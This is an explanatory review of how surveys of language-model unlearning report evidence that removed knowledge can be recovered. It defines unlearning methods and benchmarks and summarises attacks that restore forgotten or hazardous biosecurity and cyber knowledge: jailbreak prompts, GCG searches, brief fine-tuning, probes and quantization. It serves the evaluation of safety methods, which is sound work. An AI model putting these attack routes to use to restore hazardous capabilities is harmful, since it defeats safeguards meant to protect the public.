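# How surveys of language-model unlearning report evidence that removed knowledge can be recovered

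## What unlearning claims, and how recovery is measured

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained model, or the system around it, so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Large language models absorb personal details, copyrighted books and hazardous technical material from their training text. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to erasure, newspapers have sued model developers over the use of their articles, and governments worry about models that help someone build a weapon. The sure way to remove such material is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model on every request is far too expensive, so researchers look for less expensive ways to change the existing model.

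There are now many surveys of language-model unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 papers published since 2021. Newcomers, lawyers and engineers are likely to use such surveys to learn which methods work, but other researchers have recovered removed knowledge from unlearned models. Judging how well the surveys report this requires some definitions and a measure of how much knowledge was recovered.

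### The model that never saw the data

The *forget set* is the data whose influence someone wants to remove. The *retain set* is the data whose influence should stay, usually everything else in the training data. The ideal result is the *retrained model*, which a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict definition, under which unlearning is exact when it yields the same probability distribution over model parameters as retraining, counting the randomness in both procedures. Every practical test uses a finite list of prompts or something close to it, and agreement between the two models on such a list does not meet that standard, so no test score can establish exact unlearning.

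A more basic problem with this ideal is that the retrained model usually doesn't exist. Qiu and colleagues point out that retraining is generally infeasible at this scale, and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. They therefore restate the goal as a model that no longer memorizes the content of the forget set but preserves everything else. This is workable, but it replaces a comparison between two models with a claim about what one model remembers, and the result depends on how that memory is tested. Xu and colleagues also note that a fact may come from records nobody has identified, so a convenient forget set can omit some of the documents the model learned it from.

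### Three ways to train a model to forget

Most methods that retrain the weights minimize a sum of two terms. In the notation of Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper), it is

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_r$$

The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model does worse on the forget set. The retain loss $L_r$ falls as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to the original model there, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. Neither loss measures where the model stores the knowledge. Training changes the weights to lower the weighted sum, and a change that hides an answer may lower it as much as one that erases the answer.

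**Gradient ascent (GA)** is ordinary training run backwards. Its forget loss is

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. Minimizing the loss drives that probability toward zero. The hope is that reversing the training step on these examples also reverses its effects. The trouble is that the logarithm has no floor, and the push on an example does not weaken once the model has stopped producing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, watched what follows when GA runs without a retain loss: general ability soon drops to zero, the forgetting score improves for a short while and then drops too, and the model ends up writing gibberish.

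**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is their repair. It borrows from a training method that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half, with the forget set in that role. If $r = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$ compares the current model's probability with that of the original, the loss is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

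with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating gives the GA gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That factor equals 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, so NPO's first step is a GA step. As the probability of the forgotten text falls, the factor shrinks toward zero and the push dies away. When $\beta$ itself goes to zero, NPO turns back into GA. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the slide toward collapse is exponentially slower than under GA.

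**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a random direction $u$, fix it, and train the model so that its states on hazardous text move toward a scaled copy of it:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right], \qquad L_r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{ref}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

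Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the state at one chosen layer for token $t$, $h_{ref}(t)$ is the original model's state, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, $D_r$ is the retain set and $c$ sets how far the states move. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and later layers then have difficulty processing the altered states. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the states for all later tokens are distorted. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used methods, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU's changes are easy to reverse because they are largely along the dominant directions of the model's states.

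### What the forgetting benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks supply most of the scores that matter here, and a good result means something different on each.

TOFU supplies the missing retrained model by using a small, fictional forget set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, trained existing models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the dataset is small and the authors exist nowhere else, training a reference model on only the remaining ones takes little compute. For each forgotten question, the benchmark compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer (the "truth ratio"). A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's,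 and its p-value is the *forget quality*. The benchmark also reports *model utility*, which combines nine scores on other material. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested exceeded a p-value of 0.05 on the 1% task.

A high forget quality means only that the test found no significant difference between the two models' truth ratios. On the 1% task, which has 40 questions, the two distributions can differ by about 0.3 at their widest point and still pass at the 0.05 level, by the test's usual large-sample formula. On the 10% task, which has 400 questions, the margin is about 0.1. A method can also score well without changing the model's weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.0 on the 1% task for a method that subtracts a helper model's outputs from those of the original. Ren and colleagues observe that this leaves the original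 model's parameters unchanged. A nearly perfect score is therefore possible without removing any knowledge, on a benchmark that *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the field's de facto testbed.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests models on real knowledge. The ICML 2024 version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Successful unlearning brings accuracy close to that level with little loss on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. The unlearning method RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

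A low WMDP score after unlearning shows that the model no longer picks the right letter when prompted in the standard way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that answer accuracy cannot establish whether the knowledge is fully gone, because a model may contain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal, so they ran some further checks. WMDP also has no retrained reference model, so there is no direct measure of the score a model without knowledge of the hazardous material would get.

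MUSE takes in more than either. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and measure six things:

- whether the model continues a passage word for word;
- whether it answers questions about the content;
- whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data;
- how much ability it keeps on the retain set;
- how it copes with larger forget sets;
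- how it copes with one removal request after another.

The third measure comes closest to testing whether an unlearned model matches the ideal, a retrained model. It takes a standard attack for guessing whether a text was in the training data and compares the attack's success on the two models. A good score is near zero. A method can miss in either direction, because assigning the forgotten text an abnormally low probability also reveals that it was removed. Most of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested reduced word-for-word recall and factual answers to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage on this measure.

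Apart from MUSE's repeated removal requests, all of these scores describe the unlearned model as it stands, with no further training, no compression and no determined attempt to get round the unlearning.

### Removal, suppression and the routes to recovery

*Removal* eliminates the knowledge from the model, while *suppression* leaves it there but stops the model from expressing it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by which of the two their designers intend. They observe that a data protection law may require removal, whereas suppression may be enough for a filter for harmful answers. The scores above cannot distinguish the two, because a model can fail the same question whether the answer has been removed or only suppressed.

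*Recovery* is the return of supposedly removed knowledge under some test, measured against the unlearned model's own score. There are five main routes to it. In further training, an experimenter briefly trains the unlearned model on forgotten, related or even unrelated text, then tests it again. The return of knowledge this way is called *relearning*. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes less memory to run, and the rounding can undo small weight changes, including those that did the unlearning. Prompting rewords, shortens or otherwise manipulates the question without changing the weights. Reading internal states means looking for the knowledge in the model's internal vectors instead of its answers, often with a small classifier. Supplying context puts related material or examples into the prompt to see whether the model fills in the rest.

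If a test recovers the knowledge and the experimenter has ruled out other sources for it, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was not removed. A test that recovers nothing is weaker evidence of removal, because it shows only that one method failed with the effort the experimenter put into it.

### How much came back

Experiments differ in their models, tests and starting scores, and a common scale helps. Where an experiment gives the three scores it needs, the *recovered fraction* is

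$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{score after the test} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}}$$

Zero means that nothing returned, and 1 means that the model is back where it began.

In an invented example, a model scores 60% on a four-option test before unlearning and 25% afterward, the score expected from guessing. After brief further training, it scores 50%. It lost 35 points and regained 25, so the recovered fraction is 25/35, or 71%.

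That 71% may overstate how much knowledge the attack recovered, because the extra training could have taught the model something new. To check for this, researchers give the same extra training to a *control model* that never trained on the forget set. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the control rises from 25% to 40%. New learning could then explain 15 of the 25 points the unlearned model regained. If the two models learn at about the same speed, the other 10 points, or 29% of what the unlearned model lost, are hard to explain unless the knowledge was still there in some form.

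TOFU already has a reference model that can serve as the control. WMDP would need a model whose original training left out the hazardous material, which is much harder to obtain. When the extra training text or the prompt contains the forgotten answers, a recovered fraction without a control is very weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning.

The fraction has other weaknesses. It makes little sense for TOFU's forget quality, which is a p-value and does not measure an amount of knowledge. It can also mislead when unlearning pushes a model below chance. If accuracy fell from 60% to 15% and then rose to 25%, the formula would give 22%, even though the model would only be guessing. Equal gains can also look unequal. Regaining ten points on the WMDP biology questions would be 31% of what Zephyr-7B lost but only 22% of what the larger Yi-34B lost, because Yi-34B fell further (from 75.3%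 to 30.7%). The raw scores therefore need to appear alongside the fraction.

### Five questions for a survey

A survey runs few experiments of its own, if any, so the fair thing to judge is how it handles other people's. Five questions cover most of that:

1. Which of the five recovery routes does it name?
2. Does it give figures, or only say that unlearned models are "vulnerable"?
3. Where does it put the evidence: in the abstract, beside the methods concerned, or in a list of open problems near the end?
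4. Does the evidence change its judgement of the methods, or do they still appear as successes?
5. Does it state the limits of the tests, such as a missing control model or the narrow reach of a failed attack?

This yardstick comes from this comparison. None of the surveys proposed it, and a survey written to help engineers choose a method could reasonably have focused on other things.

A survey can fairly be expected to cover only results that were public before the version under discussion. Authors often revise their papers, so the relevant date is that of the version, not the first posting. Xu and colleagues, who give 25 August 2026 as the end of their review period, had far more results to cover than anyone who wrote in 2023, when hardly any of the recovery experiments existed.

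## The first surveys and the first warnings, 2023 to mid-2024

By the end of March 2024, three research groups had published evidence that knowledge can survive its supposed removal. Their results were fairly narrow, and later experiments have extended them. This section starts with them because survey authors could have read them at the time.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted fact

Only one of the three warnings had appeared by September 2023, and it was about single facts. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J, a publicly available model, and then tried to recover them. They used model editing, which changes a few weight matrices so that the model answers one question differently. They tested two editing methods, ROME, which changes a single layer, and MEMIT, which changed three layers in these experiments.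 In the standard set-up, the edit pushed the model to reply "dummy" instead of the true answer.

The attacker gets a fixed number of guesses, $B$, and wins if the true answer is among them. Over $N$ deleted facts, the success rate is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ is the attacker's list of candidates. Allowing several guesses may look lax, but Patil and colleagues have reasons for it. Someone trying to break into an account can test many passwords, and someone who asked for the deletion of a work address would hardly be satisfied if a known method kept producing it in a short list.

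Two of their three attacks read the model's internal states with the "logit lens", a technique that converts the state at a middle layer into word probabilities as though it came from the last layer. One collects the most probable words at several layers. The other collects the words whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next, on the theory that a suppressed answer must emerge at some layer before later layers suppress it. The third attack needs no access to the weights. A second model rewords the question, and the attacker samples the edited model's answers.

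On 587 facts edited with ROME, the better of the two internal attacks recovered 38% within 20 guesses and 18% with a single guess, while rewording recovered 29%. The highest rate against this standard edit was 89%, for MEMIT on a second set of 454 facts. GPT-J could state all of these facts before the edits, so the rates are roughly the share of removed facts that was recovered. They overstate that share because 20 plausible guesses at a country or a language will sometimes include the right one by chance, and the success rate does not subtract those hits. Chance inflates the 18% single-guess rate less.

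Patil and colleagues also tried to improve deletion. Their strongest defence makes the word probabilities at the middle layers as even as possible, so that no answer stands out there. With ROME on the first set of facts, it cut the success rate of both internal attacks to about 2% but barely affected rewording, which still worked 28% of the time. Adding reworded questions to the edit helped only when the attacker used exactly the same wordings. More aggressive edits made rewording less successful, but they also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points. Patil and colleagues judged deletion "tractable but difficult".

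### Eight tests of one model

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich released a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. They had trained it on text in which generic terms replaced the series' names and inventions. In February 2024, Lynch, Guo and colleagues put this model through a much wider set of tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*.

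The developers' own measure was "Familiarity". GPT-4 grades each of the model's completions from 0 to 3 for what it reveals about the books. The score is the average across completions, with a 3 counting as one point, a 2 as a fifth of a point and anything lower as zero. The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original, so the original scored about 0.39.

Four of the eight tests were attempts to raise this score again. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not raise it, but the original Llama-2 is weak in both languages, so the test could reveal little. Two jailbreak prompts, one of which asked for help remembering books that a grandmother used to read aloud, raised it modestly. Supplying the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series also raised it.

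Fourth, Lynch and colleagues trained the unlearned model further on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books, roughly 1% or 10% of the whole series. After 8,000 sentences, it scored close to the original Llama-2. The original model still scored higher after the same training, but it cannot serve as a control because it had already been trained on the books. Most of these scores appear only in charts, so a survey author could report a clear direction but few exact figures.

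The unlearning method looks worse on the tests that don't use Familiarity. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity overstated how well the method worked, since the training taught the model to avoid the books' vocabulary and Familiarity scores depend mostly on using that vocabulary. So they had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. Most of the gap between the unlearned model and the original disappeared when the questions offered two choices, and the unlearned model did better than the original when it had to give a short answer.

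They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, to pick the right answer. The probes did equally well with both models on easy questions, and the gap was fairly small on hard ones. The easy-question results call for some caution because the wrong answers were less plausible and less related to the books, so a model might reject some of them without knowledge of the books. Still, the trivia tests did not change any weights, and together with the probes they are better evidence of surviving knowledge than the further training was.

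Lynch and colleagues also reviewed the tests used in 17 earlier papers. Only one paper had tried further training, two had looked for knowledge in the model's internal states, and none had tried jailbreak prompts. Researchers had therefore seldom tested for recovery at the time of the 2023 surveys that said little about it.

### Two reassuring checks and one admission

The third warning came from the WMDP paper, published in March 2024 by Li and colleagues, who developed RMU. One version of the paper calls the method CUT and computes its direction from prompts about novices and experts instead of choosing one at random. The paper reports three relevant checks beyond the benchmark scores, two of which had favorable results.

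In the first check, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, from which Li and colleagues inferred that the method does more than hide the information. The second check used GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The search got the original Yi-34B to comply in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computation. This check covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and Li and colleagues call it qualitative.

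The third check was further training. The paper describes this experiment in an appendix and reports the outcome in one sentence of the discussion, which says that the method does not prevent people from restoring the hazardous knowledge in open-source models. But the introduction calls the method robust, based on the probes and the adversarial attack. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because a linear probe can miss knowledge that a model stores in a less accessible form, and further training on hazardous text can also teach the material again. Still, a survey author who relied on the word "robust" would have missed the one recovery route that the paper acknowledges.

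The concession matters less for the use Li and colleagues had in mind. A company that keeps its weights private can let a customer fine-tune the model, then run the unlearning before serving the result, so the customer never trains the final version. This is a reasonable defence of the method for such companies, but it doesn't help once anyone can download the weights.

Later experiments have filled some of the gaps in these early tests. The most direct follow-up, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024), found that training on harmless text also undoes RMU and an older method called LLMU, which makes it less likely that the model simply learned the knowledge anew. It also reports that simple prompting raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. Such a large relative gain requires a starting accuracy of about 5% or less, so the figure partly reflects how low the unlearned score had fallen. *Large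 Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that NPO and similar methods generally resist recovery better when the training text is related to the forgotten topic, while methods that disturb internal states resist it better when the text is unrelated. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a set of jailbreaks instead of a single one, and scores each method by the most successful jailbreak.

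### Two surveys from the spring of 2024

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a model themselves in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, which is unusual for a survey. They used the same Harry Potter model that Lynch and colleagues had examined a few weeks earlier. Their review of methods, in the fourth of seven sections, describes the technique behind the model as effectively erasing the Harry Potter material, but the results of their own test, in the fifth, are less favorable.

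Qu and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge only by prompting. They asked the model whether Ron and "Hemione" were students of Gryffindor. It answered yes and described Gryffindor's Academy as a school in the wizard world. They label this "under-unlearning" and mention another leak, about what the Philosopher's Stone does, but give no recovery rate.

The Gryffindor answer is weak evidence because the question already contains both names and the house, and a guess of "yes" would be right half the time. The answer also mentions wizards, which the question does not, so some association with the books evidently remained, but we can't tell how much from one exchange. The trivia scores from Lynch and colleagues would have been far better evidence.

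In most of the other failures that Qu and colleagues found, the model gave wrong or empty answers rather than recalling the books. It attributed the series to Michael Morpurgo, described Harry as a detective and answered one question with only line breaks. Qu and colleagues take the inconsistent answers as a sign that the unlearning was ineffective. That does not quite follow, because a model that had never been trained on the books might invent answers too.

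They cite none of the three warnings. Two were only weeks old, so leaving them out is easy to excuse, but the paper by Patil and colleagues had been public for about six months. They do conclude from the test that thorough unlearning remains a significant challenge, and residual knowledge is the first difficulty they discuss in the next section.

By contrast, Xu's April survey, *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024), describes more kinds of test but reports no results from them for language models. The third of its nine sections lists evaluation measures. One is "relearn time", the number of passes through the training data that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy, which measures recovery through further training. Xu also lists membership inference, which guesses whether a text was in the training data, and model inversion, which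 tries to reconstruct the data itself. In comparing the measures' strengths and weaknesses, Xu describes relearn time as easy to understand.

Xu warns that methods that work only through the prompt leave sensitive content in the model, and that older methods that scramble the labels of training examples may leave information in the weights. It also lists as a general drawback of approximate unlearning that private data may survive. Yet it says the Harry Potter technique effectively removed the text from the model's memory, even though this was the one case where somebody had published a detailed test with a contrary result.

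Xu cites several papers from March 2024, so Xu could have cited the February paper by Lynch and colleagues and the 2023 work by Patil and colleagues. The survey includes neither of them, nor the WMDP paper. Xu does call the results on the TOFU benchmark "frustrating" and says that methods that train the weights need improvement. But that criticism concerns poor scores on a forgetting benchmark, while the recovery experiments had raised concerns about models that scored well.

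### What a count of adversarial tests can show

A year later, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared their survey, *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, with four earlier ones. Their comparison includes a column on roughly this point, headed "Adv Evaluation" (adversarial evaluation). The table below combines their counts with the dates of the three warnings.

| Survey | First public | Warnings already public | Count by Li, Geng and colleagues |
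|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | November 2023 | Patil and colleagues | 0 |
| Sijia Liu and colleagues | February 2024 | Patil and colleagues | 5 |
| Qu and colleagues | March 2024 | all three | no entry |
| Xu | April 2024 | all three | 0 |
| Zheyuan Liu and colleagues | July 2024 | all three | 0 |

They do not define the column, but their own score is 7, and their chapter on evaluation describes eight adversarial tests: rewording, jailbreak prompts, a statistical comparison of outputs, membership inference, relearning, quantization, the removal of neurons and interventions on internal activations. The column therefore most likely counts the kinds of test that a survey describes, with two of the eight merged or one left out in their own count.

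On that reading, a survey could earn two points for the statistical comparison and membership inference without naming any way to recover removed knowledge. It could also earn all seven without reporting any figures. The count addresses only the first of the five questions set out earlier, which routes a survey names, and does so only roughly.

The count also looks wrong for at least one survey. Xu describes membership inference, which Li, Geng and colleagues class as adversarial, and relearn time, which measures how quickly forgotten performance returns. A consistent count would give Xu 1 or 2, not 0. Li, Geng and colleagues may have counted only tests tied to experiments on language models, or they may have overlooked a list of metrics carried over from older kinds of model. A zero in this column is therefore weak evidence that a survey left out recovery.

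This uncertainty matters most for *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, the July 2024 survey by Zheyuan Liu and colleagues. All three warnings had been public for about four months by then, so a zero, if correct, would be a serious omission. A zero would be much easier to excuse in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, the 2023 survey by Si and colleagues. Only the paper by Patil and colleagues was out at that point. It had appeared two months earlier and concerned model editing, which not everyone counted as unlearning. An omission by Si and colleagues could still have had consequences, because Xu borrowed their classification of language-model methods.

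*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, by Sijia Liu and colleagues, received the only high score. Its authors include Hase and Bansal, who wrote the 2023 warning with Patil, and Casper, a co-author of the eight-test paper. People who had run recovery experiments were presumably more likely to write about them. But authorship can't fully explain the score, since the team also includes the developers of LLMU, one of the methods that later failed such tests. Lynch and colleagues cite this survey when they say that few researchers had evaluated unlearning comprehensively, which suggests that the February 2024 preprint already covered the problem.

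It is less certain how much of the score of 5 belongs to that preprint. Li, Geng and colleagues date the survey to June 2024 in their table, but they cite the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. If they counted from the journal text, the score reflects the survey's coverage after another year of experiments. Covering five kinds of test would have been impressive in February 2024, when hardly anyone had run them, but it was more ordinary by 2025. The same caution applies to the 2024 survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, which also reached a journal in 2025 and which the table omits.

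## Experiments that bring knowledge back by further training, from mid-2024

The earliest tests of further training, such as the one by Lynch and colleagues, used the forgotten material itself, so the models could have relearned some of the answers. Experiments from June 2024 onward made this much less likely, mostly by keeping the tested answers out of the training text.

### Why a short training run can be enough

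A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect on its output probabilities. If unlearning adds a small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$, the probability of text $y$ after prompt $x$ becomes roughly

$$\log \pi_{\theta+\delta}(y\mid x) \approx \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top \delta$$

Unlearning searches for a $\delta$ that makes the last term very negative on the forget set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) use this approximation to argue that a minor change, especially near the final layers, can ruin a model's accuracy while leaving most of its internal states intact. The model's weights are then still close to the originals, and further training only has to cancel enough of $\delta$ to bring the answers back.

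There also seems to be little barrier between an unlearned model's weights and the original ones. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss along a straight line from the original weights to those of each of 42 models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. None of the 42 lines had a rise in loss that further training would have to overcome. Such rises appeared only in models outside this set, produced by a method that prunes whole neurons.

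Further training can move the weights back even if the training text doesn't contain the forgotten facts. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is proportional to its input $x_j$, so training changes that weight only if the text activates the input. Text that activates many of the same inputs as the forgotten text can therefore undo part of $\delta$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument holds only for small changes, so we can't use it to predict how much knowledge will return in a given case.

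### Training text without the answers

In June 2024, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) made the first systematic attempt to separate relearning from new learning. In its cleanest experiment, the small model Phi-1.5 learned the TOFU authors and then unlearned ten of them by gradient ascent. The model was then trained further on questions and answers that named only one book by each author, and tested on whether it could name the others.

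After 30 training steps, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. Hu and colleagues gave the same training to the original Phi-1.5, which had never been trained on these authors, and it named none of the other books. With this control, which most such experiments lack, the only plausible source of the titles is the unlearned model's earlier training. The test is small, though, and success fell to 20% after 60 steps as the model started to overfit its new training text.

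Their experiment on hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. They unlearned the WMDP material from Zephyr-7B, then trained the model for one or two passes on general background that GPT-4 wrote about the topics of 15 test questions, after filtering out passages that contained answers. GPT-4 then graded the model's free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67 and further training raised it to 5.2, while NPO lowered it to 1 and further training raised it to 5.08. In both cases, further training recovered 83% of the lost score. But relevant, well-written answers earn higher grades, and the unlearned model sometimes produced near-gibberish, so part of the gain is probably restored fluency.

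Hu and colleagues also built an artificial example to see what makes relearning work, and found that stronger original associations were easier to recover. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next, they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each of the original lists, the model produced "Mark" again in all 100 tests after 17 steps. With three occurrences it did so in 23 tests, and with one it never did.

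Relearning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not restore its ability to complete sentences about the same material. A recovery score on a multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. Knowing which layer RMU had changed also helped relearning considerably.

### Testing facts that the training never covered

Łucki, Wei and colleagues reported in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (September 2024) that training an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats this result. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model the answers to a large exam on biological weapons, so the training much more likely disabled the distortion that RMU applies to hazardous text. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning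 was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

Training on "unrelated" text rules out new learning, but it may be a weak attack because the text has little to do with the forgotten knowledge. Training on the forgotten facts is a stronger attack, but it can't rule out new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to avoid both problems. They split the supposedly removed facts into two groups, trained the model on one group, and tested it only on the other. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of different historical events.

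The tested facts neither appear in the training text nor follow from it, so the training can't simply be teaching them again. It can teach the model the question format or make it more likely to answer, but a model that had lost the facts would still score near chance. If accuracy on those facts rises well above chance, the information must already have been in the weights. A control model would still help to measure small gains from better test-taking, but those gains could hardly account for a large recovery.

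For facts that the models had learned in their original training, Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy before unlearning. This is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes answers that were correct by chance. On a four-option test where a model fell from 60% to 25%, recovering 88% of the original accuracy would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the way back to the original score. Even with that adjustment, most of the knowledge had survived.

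They also found that facts added in a separate round of fine-tuning were harder to recover than facts from the original training. TOFU's facts about invented authors are added by such fine-tuning, so a method that resists relearning on TOFU may do worse on knowledge from a model's original training.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five attacks through the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or internal states. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. Each step can use many examples, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the ten examples above. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites a later experiment by Bakman and colleagues (2026) that needed only one step.

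The tampering attacks were useful even for models that nobody outside the company can fine-tune. Their success rates predicted, usually cautiously, how well new prompt attacks would do. An evaluator with access to the weights can therefore fine-tune a model briefly to get an idea of what better prompts might one day extract.

### From 78.90 to zero and back

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which first appeared in May 2025, contains the most dramatic single recovery and the most instructive failures. Xu, Yue and colleagues sort the results of unlearning by two properties, and ideally forgetting has neither. Forgetting is "catastrophic" if the model also loses much of what it should keep, and "reversible" if brief further training nearly restores the model's original score on the forget set.

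The main experiments used Yi-6B with research abstracts and computer code as the forget set, and Qwen-2.5-7B with mathematics problems. They compared six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels, with either one removal request or a sequence of up to 100. After a single request, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Retraining the models on the forget set for one pass brought their accuracy back to within a few points of the original.

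The dramatic case is gradient ascent on Yi-6B after 100 requests. The metric is again accuracy on the forget set, which for abstracts and code is presumably the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. It fell from 78.90% to 0.00% and returned to 78.21% after further training, so

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{78.21-0.00}{78.90-0.00} = 0.991$$

or 99.1%. This does not mean that 99.1% of some secret had survived. Almost any competent model can predict many of the words in a research abstract, and a score of zero suggests that Yi-6B had lost that general ability too. In a neighbouring run with a slightly lower learning rate, its accuracy on retained text dropped from 65.5% to 6.2%. Much of the recovered 78 points is therefore probably the return of ordinary language skills.

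The choice of training text also matters here, because the standard version of this test trains the model on the forget set itself. Xu, Yue and colleagues repeated the experiment with different kinds and amounts of text. The table gives accuracy on the forget set after each run, with the amount of text shown as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of text | Forget set | Retained text | Unrelated text |
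|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Training on enough retained or unrelated text brought back most of the accuracy, even though neither can have taught the model the forgotten abstracts. Such text can restore the general ability to predict text. Without a control model to show how high a model can score with this ability alone, we can't tell from the 65.66% how much specific knowledge survived. The first row is easier to interpret in practical terms, since it shows that someone who holds a tenth of the forgotten text can get most of the performance back.

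Further training sometimes raised accuracy above the original model's. One version of NPO left Yi-6B's accuracy almost unchanged at 78.8%, and further training raised it to 83.8%. Xu, Yue and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have sharpened the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that extra training on the forget set taught the model something new, which would also inflate the other recoveries on the same text.

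They also tried four other ways to bring back the model that had fallen to zero:

- storing its weights with 4 bits left its accuracy at 0.00%;
- putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised it to 0.01%;
- rewording the inputs raised it to 0.03%;
- a jailbreak prompt also raised it to 0.03%.

An evaluator who used only these four tests would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, although further training restored nearly all of the score. The tests change the weights only slightly or not at all, and this model was apparently too damaged for them to work. They may succeed on a model that unlearning has changed less, so their failure here is weak evidence of how well they work in general.

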